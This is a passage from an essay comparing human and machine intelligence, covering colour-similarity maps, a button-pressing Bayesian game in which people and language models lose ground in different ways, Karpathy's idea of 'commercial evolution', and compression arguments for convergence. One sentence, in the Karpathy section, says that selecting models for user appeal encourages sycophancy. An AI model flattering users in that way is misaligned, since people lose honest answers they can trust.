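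Huh and colleagues derived a map of colour similarity from which colours appear near each other in photographs. It roughly matched human perception, and models trained on text produced a similar map. The photograph-based map used no language, but it still had a human influence, because cameras record red, green and blue light to suit the three types of colour receptor in human eyes. Huh and colleagues also point out that many AI researchers set out to imitate human reasoning. These researchers' choice of designs and benchmarks could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

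One could test whether language models copy content effects from people by training a model on text written by a program. The text would describe an invented world and include valid and invalid arguments about it, with true and false conclusions equally common in both kinds. If the model still accepted invalid arguments more often when their conclusions were true in that world, it could not have copied the error from people, and the effect would come from how the model learns. If the effect disappeared, imitation would be a better explanation of the effect in ordinary language models.

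New puzzles are a weaker remedy because they stop a model from repeating a known answer but not from applying a habit it learned from text. Training on human text can make a model look more like people than it is, but not less, so a difference that persists despite this training is good evidence of divergence.

### Similar scores by different routes

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, found such a difference. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90 percent of the time, while the others show red or green equally often. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons unavailable in each round, and then names the biased one. Forty-six people completed 100 games each, and the language models played a text version.

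The game separates two skills, collecting evidence and drawing a conclusion from it. Each button starts with a 25 percent chance of being the biased one. If a player presses button A and sees red, Bayes' rule raises A's probability to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 37.5 percent

A second red raises it to 52 percent, whereas a green on the first press would have lowered it to 6 percent. The best strategy is to always press the available button with the highest probability, then name the button with the highest probability at the end. A player who does this wins 67.8 percent of games.

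People won about 61 percent, and the best models did about as well. To see where each player lost ground, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have won with the evidence that player collected. The losses, in percentage points, were:

| Player | Lost by collecting poorer evidence | Lost by drawing a poorer conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Models using extended reasoning, on average | 5.1 | 2.9 |

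People chose their evidence almost perfectly but used it less well, while the models did the opposite. Letting the models reason at length reduced their losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 points, but reduced those from poor evidence by only 3.0. Comparing only win rates would not have shown this difference.

The models' disadvantage in choosing evidence may reflect how each learner acquired its abilities. On Griffiths's account, people should choose their observations well because limited time prevents them from making many. Text mostly contains evidence that someone else has collected, so pretraining gives a model little practice at deciding what to look at next. Guiomar and colleagues did not test this explanation. People also played a graphical version in which they could press only available buttons, which may have made collecting evidence easier for them. However, invalid presses do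 not fully explain the models' disadvantage. When the researchers excluded games with such presses, reasoning still helped the models' conclusions more than their choice of evidence.

Centaur models won about as often as a player who guessed, and no more often than comparable Llama models. Training on human choices in other experiments had not taught them the strategy people use in this one.

### Commercial evolution, survival and compression

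In *The space of minds*, a 2025 blog post, Karpathy describes animal intelligence as a single point, or a small cloud, in a large space of possible minds. Animals have to keep a body alive among rivals and allies, and failure at any task can be fatal. LLMs first learn to imitate text, then to earn rewards on tasks, and companies increasingly select them for their appeal to users, which encourages sycophancy. He calls this "commercial evolution". He thinks the objective matters more than the hardware or the learning algorithm, because it determines where a system ends up in the long run.

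The vision experiments support this view's claim about training. With the same architecture, training on repainted photographs changed a preference for texture into one for shape, and rewarding the use of human-like features improved the match with neurons. But AlphaGo Zero arrived at human moves under an objective that no animal has, and Claude developed something like a workspace although nobody rewarded it for that. Different objectives can therefore lead to some of the same solutions.

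Karpathy himself says that LLMs remain partly rooted in animal intelligence because they learn from what people have made, but he doesn't offer a way to measure how far apart two minds are. Guiomar and colleagues do this for their game by estimating traits such as how quickly each player discounts old evidence and how firmly its final choice follows the evidence. Extended reasoning usually moved models closer to people on these measures, while Centaur models remained far away. A model's distance from people on these measures can therefore change with further training or more time to reason.

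The philosopher Oisín Deery goes further than Karpathy. In *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines* (2020), he argues that a species' survival needs shape its intelligence more fundamentally than anything else does, and that intelligence should be measured against those needs. Artificial systems do not evolve, so their designers would have to supply an equivalent of survival needs, either by representing them explicitly or by replicating them. Deery sees no clear way to do either and concludes that people cannot currently build machines that are intelligent in anything like the way evolved species are.

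If "in anything like the way" means having intelligence that serves the system's own survival, Deery is right about today's commercial models, and no similarity in their abilities could refute him. If it means having similar abilities or a similar internal organisation, the early match with IT cortex and the J-space are partial counterexamples, and neither required an equivalent of survival needs. But both fall well short of a whole animal's intelligence, so they do not show that everything an animal can do is possible without such needs.

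Bakshi (2026) points out in *What General Intelligence Requires* that human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study, so it is hard to tell which of its features are necessary and which are accidents of its history. This is a problem for any claim about what intelligence requires, including both Deery's argument and the opposite claim that every capable machine will have to resemble people.

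Dittrich and Kinne argue for convergence. They argue that any system that has to predict a changing world with limited resources must compress its experience, and that compression eventually favours features that stay reliable when conditions change. A system that relies on an unreliable shortcut has to use extra resources to encode the exceptions.

An invented example shows how this could work. One network recognises cows by the grass around them, and another recognises them by their shape. The first gives the right answer a probability of 95 percent in a field and 5 percent on a beach, while the second gives it 90 percent in both places. The loss in bits is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability given to the right answer, so the first network's loss is 0.07 bits in a field and 4.32 on a beach, and the second's is 0.15 in both. Relying on grass gives a lower average loss until about 1.8 percent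 of the cows are on beaches, after which relying on shape does.

This could explain both the texture bias and why training on repainted photographs corrected it. Texture rarely misled the network in ordinary photographs but was useless in the repainted ones. It could also explain why networks with superhuman accuracy on ImageNet match the visual cortex less well, since a more accurate network can use more of the shortcuts found only in such photographs. The results of Linsley and colleagues contradict a simple version of the compression view, in which better prediction always brings machines closer to brains.

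The more careful version is harder to test because Dittrich and Kinne attribute some differences between brains and machines to different limits on energy and computation. A difference therefore need not count against their account. The main alternative is the simpler explanation that brains and networks resemble each other because their images, tasks and architectures are similar. To decide between the two, Dittrich and Kinne propose keeping the data and architecture fixed while varying how conditions change during training. If their account is right, networks trained under changes like those an animal meets should match the animal's brain better, even when they are no more accurate on ordinary images.
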